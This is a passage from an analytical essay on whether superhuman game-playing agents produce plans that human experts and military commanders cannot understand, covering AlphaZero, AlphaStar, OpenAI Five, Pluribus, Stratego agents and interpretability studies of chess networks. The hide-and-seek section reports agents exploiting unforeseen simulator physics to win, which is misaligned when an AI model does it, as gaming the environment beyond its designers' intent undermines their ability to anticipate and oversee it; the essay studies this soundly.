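Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaZero never learned from human games. In its 2017 chess match against Stockfish, it won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest, and chess players soon began discussing its style. It gave up pawns and pieces for active positions, though the benefit might not appear for many moves, and it often pushed the pawn on the edge of the board towards the enemy king.

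Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told a conference that December that AlphaZero played in an almost alien way. Kasparov wrote in Science a year later that he was pleased to find it had a dynamic style much like his own. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, and Kasparov's is the better evidence about chess. Attacking players had been sacrificing material for activity since the nineteenth century. People were surprised that a program did it so often and for so little immediate return, because earlier chess programs had a reputation for grabbing material.

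Some players complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, for instance by fixing its thinking time at one minute per move. A better-prepared opponent might have refuted some of the sacrifices. DeepMind then ran a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to those of computer chess championships. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, so its style did not work only against a weakened program.

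Most of AlphaZero's unexpected play turned out to be explainable. *Game Changer* (2019), by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, describes its recurring plans in terms any club player knows, and researchers have since extracted chess concepts from the network itself. Such explanations show why a player might push the edge pawn, but usually not why move 23 was the right moment to do it. The timing may depend on calculation that no person could repeat.

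### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in matches made public in January 2019. In DeepMind's own announcement, Wünsch said that AlphaStar had shown him strategies he had not thought of before, while Komincz said he was surprised by how human its play was.

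The way DeepMind trained the agent helps explain Komincz's remark. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the later version that reached the game's top league. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and imitation alone placed it above 84 per cent of ranked players. It then improved by playing against a league of other agents, but training still penalised it for drifting too far from the imitation and rewarded it for following the order in which human players had constructed their buildings. AlphaStar's strategies were therefore human strategies that self-play had reworked, and the designers kept them close to human play because training went much worse without the human data.

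The surprises that remained were mostly modest. AlphaStar built more workers at a base than players thought worthwhile, which uses up money early but leaves some workers to spare when the enemy raids. Players understood the benefit after watching a few games. Some of AlphaStar's success was not strategic. It controlled large groups of units with a speed and precision that no person could match, and the version that beat the two professionals could see everything visible to its side at once instead of moving a camera around the map. Komincz won a later exhibition game against a version that had to use the camera. He kept sending a small raiding party into its base, and the agent responded by marching its whole army back and forth, with no deep plan behind the marches.

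In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. OpenAI Five, a team of agents that learned by self-play without human games, beat the reigning world champions OG by two games to nil in April 2019, under rules that limited both sides to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) quotes a person it describes as one of the world's best players as saying, "It did things that we had never seen anybody else do". A footnote identifies the speaker as William "Blitz" Lee, but not where or when he said it. Lee was better known as a commentator and former professional, and he had been on a team of commentators and ex-professionals that lost to OpenAI Five in 2018.

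The rest of the quotation counts against opacity. Lee said that players now copied the agents' style, and that when he saw one of the agents' moves, it clicked and he wondered why people weren't already doing it. An expert understood these unforeseen plans almost as soon as he saw them. At least one of the plans was not new. OpenAI's June 2018 announcement describes the agents giving up the part of the map that was easiest for them to defend in order to take over the enemy's equivalent part. Professional teams had already adopted this tactic, and Lee said he had learned it only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him.

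Andrulis and colleagues cite move 37 and OpenAI Five to argue that people can expect similar superhuman surprises in real applications. That is possible, but both examples come from games with exact rules, which an agent could practise millions of times, and both became examples because the agent won. A fair estimate would also have to count the agents that tried something strange and lost, which hardly anyone writes about.

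### Hide-and-seek and simulated dogfights

Agents sometimes surprise even the people who built them. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained small teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders got a reward for staying out of sight, and the seekers got one for seeing them. Agents could move the objects and lock them in place, but they got no reward for touching them.

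At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. The hiders then learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps out of reach before the seekers were allowed to move. The researchers had expected the contest to end there. After about 380 million games, however, the seekers began using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

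Other runs produced cruder tricks. Some hiders got rid of the ramps by forcing them through the outer walls, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at an angle. Anyone who knows how the physics engine works can explain all of this behavior after watching the recordings. The builders knew the rules as well as anyone could, but, as with Eurisko's crews of 101, they failed to foresee the plan because they hadn't noticed what those rules allowed. This is discouraging for people who hope to anticipate an agent's plans by inspecting the simulator it trained in.

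The best-known military example also comes from a simulator. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another using only guns. The winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot, whom DARPA named only by his callsign, Banger, said during the broadcast that the standard things fighter pilots do weren't working.

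Pilots easily understood what the agent did. It flew straight at its opponent and fired accurately just before the two aircraft passed each other. US Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision, so pilots do not practise them. In the simulation, a collision could not kill anyone. The agent also continuously received the other aircraft's exact position and motion, which a real pilot has to judge by eye and instruments. Its plan was unforeseen at most, rather than opaque, and people had already considered part of it and ruled it out.

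Five simulated wins could not show whether the agent would work outside the simulator. DARPA later flew AI agents in a modified F-16, including against a crewed F-16 in 2023, but did not announce who won.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

If experts can learn to understand machine play, their own play should eventually show it. Go is the best place to check this, because professionals have recorded their games for decades and now have superhuman programs on their own computers. Lee (2024) says in *8 years later* that players around the world have used AlphaGo to search for new moves and strategies.

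Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the effect in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's own preferred move. They treated a smaller gap between the two as a sign of a better decision. They also recorded whether each move was novel, meaning that it produced a sequence of moves not seen in earlier games.

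Decision quality changed little for most of those seven decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. At the same time, novel moves became more frequent and more closely associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional openings and explore.

Players' moves are scored by a program of the same general kind as the ones they were studying, so playing more like the machine counts as playing better. That is mostly reasonable, because these programs are so much stronger than people. A more serious problem is that the scores measure players' choices but not their understanding, so a professional who has memorised a program's opening gets the same score as one who could explain it. A rise in scores over time could also have other causes, such as better training or more online play.

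In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 749,190 professional moves from before and after a strong Go program became publicly available. Players made fewer and smaller errors afterwards, and the improvement was greatest early in the game. Younger players and those in countries with more exposure to AI improved more. That is what one would expect if the program caused the improvement, although young players might have been improving faster anyway.

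Go players' expectations have also changed. An interviewee in Lantz's *Go Lives* recalls that when AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017, people still thought Ke had a chance. By the time Shin Jinseo, the leading human player, faced KataGo, everyone knew the program was superhuman. Professionals no longer mistake a strange move from KataGo for an operator's error. They will probably assume the move is good and study it later to find out why.

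Go players have had unusually favourable conditions for learning to understand a program's unexpected moves. The rules stayed the same, and players had years in which they could consult a program about any position as often as they liked. Eurisko's opponents had one year before they faced its next fleet, under changed rules, and it surprised them again.

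## Why optimisation against opponents may carry plans beyond human understanding

Surprises in past games do not show that future agents will be harder to follow. For that, people need an argument about how agents learn, and the usual one has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards an agent for winning, and nothing rewards it for being understood.
2. Wide search reaches plans outside human practice.
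3. Opponents punish predictability, so a strong agent has to be hard to predict.
4. The more original a plan is, the less a commander can follow it.
5. Stronger agents will therefore be more opaque.

Andrulis and colleagues argued in 2020 that training by reward specifies the problem but not the solution, so agents can find strategies that experts did not expect and struggle to explain. The point about predictability comes from game theory, and Hill and Blair made the claim about originality in September 2025.

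The argument uses "opaque" to mean both "unforeseen" and "unexplained". An agent that opponents cannot predict produces unforeseen plans, but Hill and Blair worry mainly about unexplained ones. Evidence that plans are unforeseen is easily mistaken for evidence that they are unexplained, and vice versa.

### Rewarding only the win

Many of the strongest game-playing agents are rewarded only for the result of a game. The Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues received only 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, in practice games that lasted about 730 turns on average. An earlier agent by two of the same researchers first learned from recordings of expert games. It then received extra rewards for making progress during a game, because self-play without them had settled on an over-aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The newer agent had neither form of human help and beat the older one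 in 22 of 23 games, losing once when its connection failed.

In a separate comparison, Straka and colleagues found that extra rewards put agents about 150 points ahead on the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, after 24 hours of training, but 90 points ahead after 48 hours. If the lead also shrinks with training in other games, developers with enough computing power will have less and less reason to build human ideas into their agents.

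But a reward that ignores whether humans understand a plan does not favour obscure plans either. If the best plans in a game are simple, an agent rewarded only for winning will learn simple plans. Developers can also restrict behaviour they dislike. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind's agent DeepNash used to shuffle a piece back and forth to threaten a weaker one. This annoyed human opponents and sometimes turned a winnable game into a draw, so the developers added a rule against it. Neither team tried rewarding an agent for being understood, so their results cannot show how much playing strength it would lose.

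### Searching outside human practice

The poker program Pluribus is a good test of whether search leads away from human habits, because it learned without any human games. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm explain that it started by playing at random against copies of itself and gradually shifted towards actions that would have done better. They estimate that computing its basic strategy would have cost about $144 in rented computer time.

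Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker, played 10,000 hands against the program Pluribus over 12 days, five at a time. Pluribus won an average of 48 big blinds per thousand hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). That is a very high rate against such players, although the standard error was 25. In a second experiment, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 big blinds per thousand hands with a standard error of 15.

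Pluribus made "donk bets" far more often than professional poker players, who usually consider them a mistake. A player makes a donk bet by ending one round of betting with a call, which only matches an opponent's bet, and then opening the next round with a bet. Its play did support the professionals' advice against "limping", which means entering a hand by matching the big blind instead of raising. Pluribus tried limping early in its training but gradually gave it up, except in the small blind, where a player has already put in half the amount.

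The donk bet was unusual, but people treated it as something they could learn. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, Noam Brown said some of the program's strategies might change how professionals play. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* gave the donk bet as its example of what people could start learning even though the team had withheld the code. But copying the habit is easier than knowing which hands to use it with.

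Stratego agents also mix familiar human strategies with ones that people tend to avoid. Like strong human players, DeepNash usually puts its Flag, the piece it must not lose, on the back row behind Bombs, and seldom puts Bombs on the front row. Ataraxos, a later and stronger agent by Sokota and colleagues, more often hides its Flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It also uses some bluffs that people consider too risky to play.

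Unconstrained search can also produce bad plans. Ataraxos searches before each move, but a penalty discourages it from straying far from the policy it learned in training. When Sokota and colleagues removed that penalty, Ataraxos's rating fell from about 2,220 to 1,730, below the 2,095 it scored without search. The search had found moves that exploited quirks in Ataraxos's own network but did not work against other opponents. Experts would often have been right to distrust a strange move from that version.

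The premise is weaker for language models, which first learn from human writing, so a model asked for a campaign plan starts from what people have written about strategy. Further training by reward could pull it away from human strategy, and DeepMind had to penalise its StarCraft agent for departing from human play. But developers would need a way to score the plans, and no simulator of war is as reliable as the rules of a board game.

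### What opponents can punish

A small example shows exactly what predictability costs. An attacker can strike one of two targets, worth 3 and 1, while a defender can guard only one of them. Both choose in secret, and a guarded target yields nothing. The attacker's gains are:

| | Defender guards the 3 | Defender guards the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes the 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker strikes the 1 | 1 | 0 |

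An attacker who always strikes the valuable target gets nothing once the defender notices. Suppose instead that the attacker strikes it with probability *p*. If the defender guards the valuable target, the attacker gains 1 − *p* on average, and if the defender guards the other one, the attacker gains 3*p*. The defender will choose whichever is smaller. As *p* rises, one of these amounts falls and the other grows, so the attacker does best where they are equal:

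1 − *p* = 3*p*, which gives *p* = 1/4

The same reasoning applies to the defender, who guards the valuable target with probability *q*. Striking that target gains the attacker 3(1 − *q*) on average and striking the other gains *q*, so the defender sets

3(1 − *q*) = *q*, which gives *q* = 3/4

The attacker then gains 3/4 on average. These mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The attacker mostly strikes the less valuable target because the defender mostly guards the more valuable one.

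Each strike remains uncertain even to someone who knows all this. The average surprise is

−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits

and no amount of study will reduce it. Yet the attacker's policy is fully explained. The attacker could even publish it, and the defender still could not push the average gain below 3/4. Opponents can punish a predictable action, but in this game they gain nothing from understanding the policy behind it.

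The attacker's own commander can learn the policy and see which target the random draw has picked before the strike. The commander may be tempted to overrule the draw, because it will usually pick the less valuable target and there is no reason for that particular choice beyond the draw itself. But a commander who always overrules it in favour of the more valuable target becomes predictable, and a defender who learns this habit can reduce the attacker's gain to zero.

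Skill also does not necessarily make the attacker less predictable. A beginner who chooses each target by tossing a fair coin produces one bit of surprise per strike, more than the equilibrium attacker does. But a defender who always guards the valuable target holds this beginner to an average gain of 1/2.

The pressure to be unpredictable does not apply to chess or Go, so it cannot explain AlphaGo's move 37. Perolat and colleagues point out that when two opposed players take turns and can see everything, always playing the best move is enough, without any need to randomise.

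Opponents also need a chance to find the pattern. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents as they gained experience against them, possibly because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. Armies fight far fewer campaigns than gamers play games, so an enemy would have less chance to learn this way unless it obtained a copy of the planning program to practise against.

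### Randomness in poker and Stratego

Pluribus faces the attacker's problem on a larger scale. If it bet only when it had the best possible hand, opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet. It therefore calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balances these choices so that a bet does not reveal its hand, and then acts on its real cards.

The professionals were familiar with this idea. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Darren Elias, who played against five copies of the program, as saying that its main strength was its use of mixed strategies. "That's the same thing that humans try to do", he said, but most people cannot randomise accurately and consistently. He understood the method and was describing people's failure to carry it out. Michie's human window was meant to capture this difference between understanding a method and being able to carry it out.

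DeepNash learns to randomise by a method designed to approach an equilibrium. Ordinary self-play can go round in circles. In the two-target game, the attacker might switch to the cheaper target, the defender follow, the attacker switch back, and so on. To damp this, Perolat and colleagues replace each player's reward *r* with

*r* − *η* log(*π*(*a*)/*π*_ref(*a*)) + *η* log(*π*′(*b*)/*π*′_ref(*b*))

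Here *π*(*a*) is the probability the player gives to its own action *a*, *π*′(*b*) is the probability the opponent gives to its action *b*, and the "ref" versions come from an earlier reference policy. *η* sets the weight of the extra terms. A player loses reward for making an action much more likely than the reference policy does, and gains reward when the opponent does so. Training continues until the two policies settle, then they become the new reference and training starts again. In small games, repeating this provably leads to an equilibrium. Stratego is far too large to solve exactly, so DeepNash only approximates an equilibrium.

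The resulting agent can arrange its pieces in billions of ways. It occasionally leaves its Flag without a wall of Bombs. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, agrees that this is good play because it makes the Flag harder to find late in the game.

DeepNash's bluffs are also easy to follow afterwards. In one game it chased an opponent's strong piece with a weak Scout, as if the Scout were its highest piece, the 10. The opponent sent a Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost the Spy to the Scout. Another opponent saw DeepNash advance its real 10, apparently took this for a bluff, attacked with an 8 and lost the 8. The two tricks support each other because an opponent who could rule out one would know how to answer the other.

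Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer would. Their explanations are sensible, but they come from interpreting the games rather than inspecting the network. In one position, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave that move no probability, and they suggest it was probably keeping the 9's identity hidden.

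Some of DeepNash's unpredictability was error. The trained policy often gave a small probability to obvious blunders, and a Stratego game can last 2,000 moves, so the agent would eventually make some of them. To make it stronger, the developers had it drop moves with a probability below 3 per cent and round the remaining probabilities to sixteenths, which also made it more predictable. They took care to leave enough randomness that opponents could not easily exploit it.

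DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and reached third place in both the yearly and all-time rankings. Sokota and colleagues think this record overstates its strength. By then most strong players had left the site, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the top-ranked players who tried it.

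Ataraxos passed a harder test against Pim Niemeijer, who knew that its strategy would not adapt to his and had three weeks of games in which to find a weakness. He won only one of 20 games. However, the randomness in Ataraxos's opening arrangements and moves fell steadily as it improved during training. If the randomness fell too fast, the agent stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. A strong Stratego agent therefore needs some randomness, but it uses less than one that has barely started learning.

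### Original plans and the commander's understanding

Hill and Blair argue that the more creative and "non-obvious" an AI's judgment is, the less readily commanders will understand it. They reason that commanders are used to explanations based on familiar principles, historical comparisons and clear causes, whereas an AI may use rules of thumb that it developed purely for performance. They therefore want commanders to rely on cross-checks between independently built AIs instead of explanations.

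An original plan has few precedents, so a commander cannot make sense of it by remembering a similar one. But people can still explain why such a plan works, as Lenat did for Eurisko's fleet.

Hill and Blair describe a commander's understanding of a plan as "inversely proportional" to the plan's originality. Taken literally, this would mean that doubling the originality halves the understanding. They presumably mean it more loosely, but they support it with two examples, AlphaGo's move 37 and AlphaStar's unusual strategies in StarCraft II, and give no measurements. Two examples cannot establish even a loose trend, especially since writers remember both for being strange.

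A Dota 2 player said that OpenAI Five's new moves made sense to him as soon as he saw them, so a plan can be new without being hard to understand. Length can also make a plan impossible to follow, even when the plan is unoriginal. A supply schedule with ten thousand deliveries may use no new idea and still be too long for any officer to check by hand.

If a "non-obvious" plan is one whose merit an expert does not see at once, then non-obvious plans are hard to understand immediately by definition, and commanders learn nothing new from the claim that they are. An empirical claim would need a measure of originality that does not depend on whether anyone understands the plan.

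Complexity, more than novelty, may make plans hard to understand. Eurisko's fleet depended on a few new ideas, each of which a person could learn. The king-and-rook defence that defeated two chess masters had a familiar goal, keeping the rook, but no one could find a short reason for its individual moves. If this pattern is general, commanders should worry less about new ideas than about plans whose success depends on many small calculations.

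### Testing the claim about originality

For a fair test, researchers could take several hundred positions at random from an agent's games and ask experts to give probabilities for its next few actions before seeing them. This would measure, in bits, how unexpected each plan was. The researchers would also need to score each plan's quality, for instance by having strong programs play the position out many times. They should mix in plans by human experts and some deliberately bad ones, or the participants may assume that any strange plan is brilliant.

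Understanding is harder to measure. Researchers could change one detail of the position and ask experts whether the plan still works, or have the opponent do something unexpected and ask what should happen next. People who know why a plan works should answer these questions better than people who have only seen it succeed. This would be a better test than asking experts whether they understand the plan, which would mostly measure their confidence. The researchers should test the experts after ten minutes and again after a month. A commander with an hour to decide needs the first result, while the second matters more to an army deciding whether its officers could ever learn to work with the system.

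If optimising against opponents carries plans beyond human understanding, experts should score worse on questions about surprising plans than on questions about equally good but less surprising ones. The claim would be doubtful if that difference disappeared when researchers compared plans that needed equal amounts of calculation. In games like poker, where a good policy chooses some actions at random, the questions should be about the policy rather than a single action, since nobody can explain why a random draw came out as it did.

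Such a test is feasible for Go and chess, where strong programs and experts are easy to find. Scoring the quality of military plans would be much less reliable, so even a clear result from games would leave some doubt about whether it applies to war.

### Strength and opacity

The game Generals.io gives some support to the conclusion that stronger agents will be more opaque. Until recently its best program was Human.exe, which tries about thirty kinds of plan in a fixed order each turn and plays the first that applies. A programmer can trace each of its moves to a rule. Human.exe lost all 13 of its rated games against a neural network built by Straka and colleagues.

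That comparison is between two different designs, however, and a third program makes it less convincing. The same researchers' earlier agent was also a neural network, with no written rules to trace, and it won only 54.8 per cent of 529 games against Human.exe. Moving from rules to a network made the program much harder to read but only slightly stronger. The much larger gain in strength came later, between that network and the next.

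Expert Stratego players describe Ataraxos as hard to read, meaning that its movements reveal little about which piece is which, as good play should. They could list many of its habits in ordinary language, such as saving its Scouts for late in the game and stalling stubbornly when behind. But they also said that it seemed unnaturally lucky, with the right pieces always in the right places, which suggests that they could not see why its gambles worked.

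Some strong play can be described by short rules. The solution to one two-player form of poker takes up about six terabytes, but Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, looked for rules that a person could remember. They studied a miniature game with a ten-card deck, in which each player puts 50 cents into the pot and receives one card. One player may then bet up to $3, and the other must match the bet or fold.

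When every card is equally likely, the equilibrium is already fairly easy to understand. The first player bets $1.80 with a 10, 60 cents with a 9, 30 cents with an 8, 10 cents with a 7, and nothing with cards from 3 to 6. With a 1 or a 2, the player sometimes or always bluffs, using the same four amounts so that no bet reveals a strong card.

Ganzfried and Yusuf then varied how likely each player was to receive each card, solved 100,000 versions of the game, and used most of a large sample of them to train a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. From a tree four questions deep they read off two rules:

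- If a hand beats between 20 and 80 per cent of the hands the opponent might hold, bet nothing or almost nothing.
- If a hand beats 95 per cent of them, and at least a tenth of the opponent's possible hands are strong, bet everything.

The reason for the first rule is that when a player bets with a middling hand, opponents with worse hands tend to fold and those with better hands tend to stay in, so the bet gains little.

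The rules are only approximate. They do not cover the weakest hands, so a player who relied on them alone would not know when to bluff. In the version with equally likely cards, the second rule gives a bet of $3 for a player holding a 10, but the equilibrium bet is $1.80. Ganzfried and Yusuf judged the tree by how close its bets came to the equilibrium bets. They did not measure how much a clever opponent could win against it, leaving that for later work.

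Andrulis and colleagues doubt that a simplified model could meaningfully preserve a superhuman strategy. The miniature game, with one round of betting and no raises, is too small to settle the question. To find out whether strength requires opacity, researchers would have to make a version of a strong agent that people can learn, play it against the original, and measure how much it loses.

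## Reading a plan from inside a trained network

Researchers with a copy of an agent's network have tried to find the reasons for its moves in the numbers the network computes before choosing each move.

Each layer of a network turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another, and the network computes its move probabilities from the last list. One of AlphaZero's late layers has 16,384 activations for every position. A single activation may not mean anything to a person, so researchers look for patterns across many of them.

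### Looking for concepts that people already have

The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that predicts a fact about a position from the activations alone. To find out whether a chess network encodes king safety, researchers collect thousands of positions, score the king's safety in each, and fit the probe to some of them. If the probe then predicts the scores for the remaining positions, the activations contain that information in an easily extracted form.

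In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues probed a network trained without human games and found many human chess concepts in it. Self-play had therefore not produced an entirely alien representation of chess. But a probe can find only what its designers look for, and McGrath and colleagues mostly looked for concepts that players had already named, one position at a time.

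A successful probe may have computed the answer itself rather than read it from the network, so researchers compare it with a probe fitted to an untrained network or to the raw board. Even if the trained network contains the information, it may not use it to choose a move. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the move changes.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

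In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's search to look for concepts that people lack, because labelled examples of such concepts are not available. In each position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. They assumed that some concept explains this choice and corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space. The direction is a list of weights **v**, one for each activation. A position's score on the concept is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its weight.

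They looked for weights that score each position in the preferred line at least as high as the position at the same depth in a rejected line:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ for every depth *t*

Here **z**⁺ₜ and **z**⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected lines. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored, and keeping it small leaves most weights at zero, so the concept depends on relatively few activations. If the point of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality runs the other way. (Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution in which every weight is zero, so a working version has to exclude it, for instance by requiring a minimum gap between the scores.)

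The approach worked well on concepts that people had already labelled. The inequality held in 99 per cent of cases outside the fitting data for the presence of particular pieces, and in 92 per cent for a standard set of strategic themes. When the researchers nudged the activations along the direction for one of these themes, the network solved more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the direction influenced its moves.

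They looked for unfamiliar concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then discarded, in two steps, most of the concepts they found.

First, a concept had to be teachable to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept. Schut and colleagues trained it on some of those positions, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

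Second, a concept had to be novel. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top-level human games through the network, then found which directions the activations covered in each set. They kept a concept if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates after both steps.

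In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, the activations from its own games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games spanned 7,857. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero's play contains concepts missing from human play. This is weak evidence, because both numbers describe how AlphaZero's network responds. A position that people seldom reach could produce unusual activations without involving any idea that would be new to them.

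Four grandmasters took part in the human study: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four surviving concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of the lines from its search, but without any description of the concept in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

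| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles over all three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

These percentages are based on few puzzles. Each test had 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who improved by one puzzle. Together the four solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. If all the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in a hundred. But one player's answers to four puzzles on the same concept are unlikely to be independent.

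In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero put it on g5 first, expecting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This seems to waste a move, but the advanced pawn weakens the cover around Black's king, and in one line that weakness lets White soundly sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster had not foreseen the bishop move but called it clever after seeing the lines, and added their own reason for it, that the pawn would give White's pawns something to attack. This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

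Another concept involved valuing space above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but missed AlphaZero's move in a different one afterwards.

### How much the grandmaster study proves

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, although they had made that comparison for the student networks. The second test also used different puzzles from the first, and these may have been easier.

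An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster who noticed that the program tends to play odd bishop moves and gives little weight to material could score higher without grasping any particular concept. The scoring could also understate what players had learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

According to the preprint, AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The study cannot establish this for everything the network has learned, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that lay along a single direction and that another network could learn from examples. The discarded 97.6 per cent of candidates is not a measure of what people cannot learn, since many of them may have been familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The abstract of the journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI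 Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious, calling the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

The study gives some evidence that the world's best players can learn some of what self-play added to chess, but only a larger study could show how much. Michie wanted designers to bring machine methods inside the human window, and this is one of the few attempts to do so with a superhuman agent. However, a commander is unlikely to know war as well as Kramnik knows chess, or to have a supply of solved puzzles to practise on.

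### Future moves inside a chess network

A player may learn a plan's purpose from a concept without learning the moves. Researchers have also found traces of future moves in the activations of a chess network, even when the network plays without a search tree.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program based on the same principles as AlphaZero. Its network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network without the search that normally accompanies it. From 900,000 puzzles with one winning move each, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook.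 The knight move makes little sense without the rook move, which is the third move in the line, counting both sides' moves.

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the choice of the first move depends on the third. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for a single square from the changed version into the original. If the winning move then becomes much less likely, that square held information the network needed. They measured the effect in log odds, which for a probability *p* is

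log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

In layer 10, copying the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had changed, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

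They also found a component that passes information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's, mainly through one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind in the network. Setting that number to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

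This is good evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that require looking ahead, so it remains unclear how much the network does so when choosing an ordinary quiet move. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles in which the network rated two moves about equally. Disrupting the follow-up to one move often made the other more likely, which would be expected if the network compares both lines. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, although the probe used to detect them was much less accurate at that distance. The network handled lines that end in checkmate differently from others. Cruz could not determine whether any of this was true planning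 or sophisticated pattern matching.

An overseer may care less about that distinction than about whether the traces predict what the agent will do.

### Solutions that the network finds and drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) turned the activations after each of Leela's layers into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

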